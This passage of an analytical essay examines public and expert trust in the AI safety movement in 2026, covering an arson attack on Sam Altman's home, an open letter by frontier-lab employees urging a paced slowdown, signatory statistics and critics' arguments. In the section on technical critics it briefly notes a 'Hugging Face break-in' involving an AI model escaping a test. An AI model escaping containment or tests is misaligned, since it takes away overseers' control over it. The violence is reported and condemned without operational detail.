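The Center for AI Safety parted with Sherman a little over two weeks after hiring him as director of public engagement. Clips had surfaced from a podcast in which he said people should respond to the AI race by going to the companies' laboratories to "burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down. His departure shows that the center feared association with him would hurt its reputation, but it does not show that researchers had begun to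 distrust the center. Even so, the center later helped start Humans First, which then recruited Amy Kremer despite her own controversial past.

### Public anger after the attack on Sam Altman

Early on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested Daniel Alejandro Moreno-Gama, 20, outside the company's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. In his backpack they reportedly found a manifesto that listed the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about extinction from AI, and reportedly posted 34 messages over about two years in the public chat group of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence.

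People in the AI world also condemned the attack, but many others celebrated it on social media, some under their own names. Transformer's April essay argued that the attack may have been foreseeable, because the safety community had warned the public about human extinction from AI before building a coalition through which frightened or angry people could do something about it. The essay held that organised politics gives anger an outlet. Climate campaigners have warned of an existential threat for decades without the violence against oil executives that one might expect if such warnings reliably radicalised people.

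The argument explains why strangers cheered the attack better than it explains the attack itself. Those strangers seemed to resent billionaires, and a movement about jobs and corporate power might give them a better outlet. But the suspect had written about extinction, and he had already found a lawful organisation with protests he could join. A larger movement would also attract more unstable people and have less control over them, as Transformer had acknowledged in an earlier article. One attack is not enough evidence to tell which effect is stronger, and Instagram comments are a poor guide to how many people approve of violence.

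The attack is a hard test of whether people who warn of extinction suffer guilt by association. OpenAI's staff had more reason than almost anyone to turn against them, but less than four months later, about 350 employees signed a public statement that AI development might outrun human control.

### The employees' letter

"Pacing the Frontier" appeared on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The signatories, all employees of AI companies, wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. They saw "a real risk" that capabilities would then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them, and noted that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier". Nolan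 (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the tools were meant for use if a slowdown became necessary.

A copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, had 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 a few days later. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduced a comparison of the number of signatures from three companies with each company's employee count on LinkedIn.

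| Company | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The overall share who signed was about 4%, but senior researchers were much more likely to sign, including the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI. This is the best direct evidence available about a technical audience. By July, Bannon, Sanders and Marjorie Taylor Greene had all campaigned for restraints on AI, and Humans First had held its day of protest ten days earlier. Encode, which helped to organise the letter, had fought the 2025 moratorium in the same alliance as populists. Leading AI researchers were still willing to put their names to the worry about losing control, despite this populist involvement.

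The letter does not prove that the alliances with populists did no harm. Nobody had asked the same people to sign the same text a year earlier. The break-in is enough to explain why so many signed, and more might have signed if the populists had stayed away. Signatories also did not have to endorse any populist, because the letter leaves out data centers, jobs, religion and oligarchs. Nobody has tested whether AI researchers respond differently to the same proposal when Bannon's name is on it.

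The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that the signatories disagree with one another, and so do the about 70 who added public comments. David Clyde, who works on training OpenAI's models, feared every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. His colleague Dylan Moore wanted the United States to keep its lead. Another OpenAI employee, Joseph Krisciunas, called his endorsement conflicted because he opposed regulatory capture.

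Some comments resembled populist appeals. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic listed risks to labour markets, democratic institutions and the environment, and called for binding regulation immediately. Toby Scales of Google Cloud wrote that "the demands of capital markets" must not be the only force shaping the technology. A few comments cannot represent thousands of employees, but they show that some people inside the companies share everyday concerns.

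Mowshowitz thinks the careful wording made the letter possible. The drafters asked for preparation instead of an immediate slowdown, used "pace" instead of "pause", and did not spell out the danger of extinction. This allowed people with quite different estimates of the risk to sign. He believes the word "stop" would have lost many of them. That is plausible but untested, because nobody circulated a blunter version.

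Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, welcomed the letter but accused its drafters of "softpedaling". He criticised the opening, which says AI could create a dramatically better future but "that outcome is not guaranteed". Experts disagree, he wrote, about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is nearer 2% or above 90%, and he argued that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed about it in that way. He objected most strongly to the phrase "To realize AI's potential", which he thought presented AI as a good thing that needs only a little extra care. He also thought "emerging risks" let readers picture today's break-ins when signatories meant machines that could replace humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but defended it as necessary to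 get signatures.

Elected officials soon used the letter's wording. In a September letter to the companies, posted on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI argued that coordinated efforts to "pace the frontier" were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. These legislators were already sympathetic, so their letter shows that they found the employees' phrase useful, but not that it changed their minds. One of Mowshowitz's readers, who sometimes talks to policymakers, said that public statements by credible people give officials cover to act. Another compared the signatories to the physicists who opposed nuclear weapons and had little influence.

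### Technical critics who reject the argument itself

Some researchers distrust AI safety advocates for reasons unrelated to the advocates' allies. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) sort opinions by whether a person takes seriously AI's power to transform society, and whether they take seriously the obstacles, such as laws, habits and slow organisations, that limit what AI can change.

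Kapoor and his co-authors think many AI chief executives answer yes to the first question and ignore the second, believing that a superintelligence would overcome every obstacle. The group finds it surprising that some of the industry's fiercest critics share this belief and so concentrate on slowing AI's capabilities. Other people, in the group's view, understand the obstacles but treat existing jobs and institutions as fixed and want to protect them from change. The group gives the example of resistance to self-driving cars, which it considers safer than human drivers.

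They therefore object to both halves of the populist alliance. They would tell safety researchers that controlling the models is only one defence among many, and tell groups opposed to driverless trucks on the roads that the status quo is not always worth keeping. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but their priority is a society that can withstand harm from AI systems that are already widely available, together with serious reform of its institutions. They also test whether AI agents can do open-ended research, and report that expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Results on such tests might change their minds about how fast AI will improve, but a break between the safety movement and Bannon would not.

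Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the case for extinction has no standard version for a critic to answer and, as the title suggests, that no evidence could refute it. They work at Mechanize, a company that wants AI to automate jobs, so they have a commercial interest in the dispute. One reader replied that they were unfairly refusing to consider any argument without empirical evidence. The Hugging Face break-in has since provided some empirical evidence, though only about a model escaping a test. To win the trust of such critics, advocates need clearer predictions more than different allies.

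### When caution costs trust

Experts can also lose trust by holding back. In about 2024, 17 prominent people in AI safety answered a survey about the community's biggest mistakes. Transformer reports that the most common complaints were overly theoretical arguments and "being too insular". Ngo, one of the 17, thought the field had put too much effort into fundraising and back-room deals at the expense of its public image. He said outsiders could not easily tell whether the field was acting on its stated motives or trying to gain power, since both would often lead to the same actions. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, compared the field's part in founding AI companies to climate campaigners founding the three largest oil companies.

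Although the views of seventeen insiders can't establish how much trust the field has lost with anyone else, they show that some of its own experts see secrecy and closeness to the companies as the more serious threat to its credibility. Alfour makes the harshest version of this complaint. A donor who fears extinction can invest in Anthropic, an engineer can join a company's safety team, and a policy specialist can work at a think tank that rarely mentions extinction. Each choice is defensible, he writes, but together they have meant that for ten years hardly anyone told the public about the risk. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US similarly objects to safety advocates who divide the companies into good and bad when all of them are in the same race.

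Amodei's caution has drawn the same criticism. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* noted that he expected powerful AI within one or two years but wanted to start with transparency laws and add stronger rules later. If he was right about the timing, the stronger rules might come too late. He has since called for much more, including government power to block training. People who remember his earlier position could conclude that he responded to new evidence, or that he had asked for less than he thought necessary.

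The employees' letter has the same weakness. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Altman telling a podcast, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development". Company support made the letter more influential but also gave critics a reason to ask what it left out.

Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger both worked at Anthropic when they signed the letter. Six weeks later, both publicly warned of extinction. Their warnings don't contradict the letter, but someone who had read only the letter would not have known that they thought the danger was so great.
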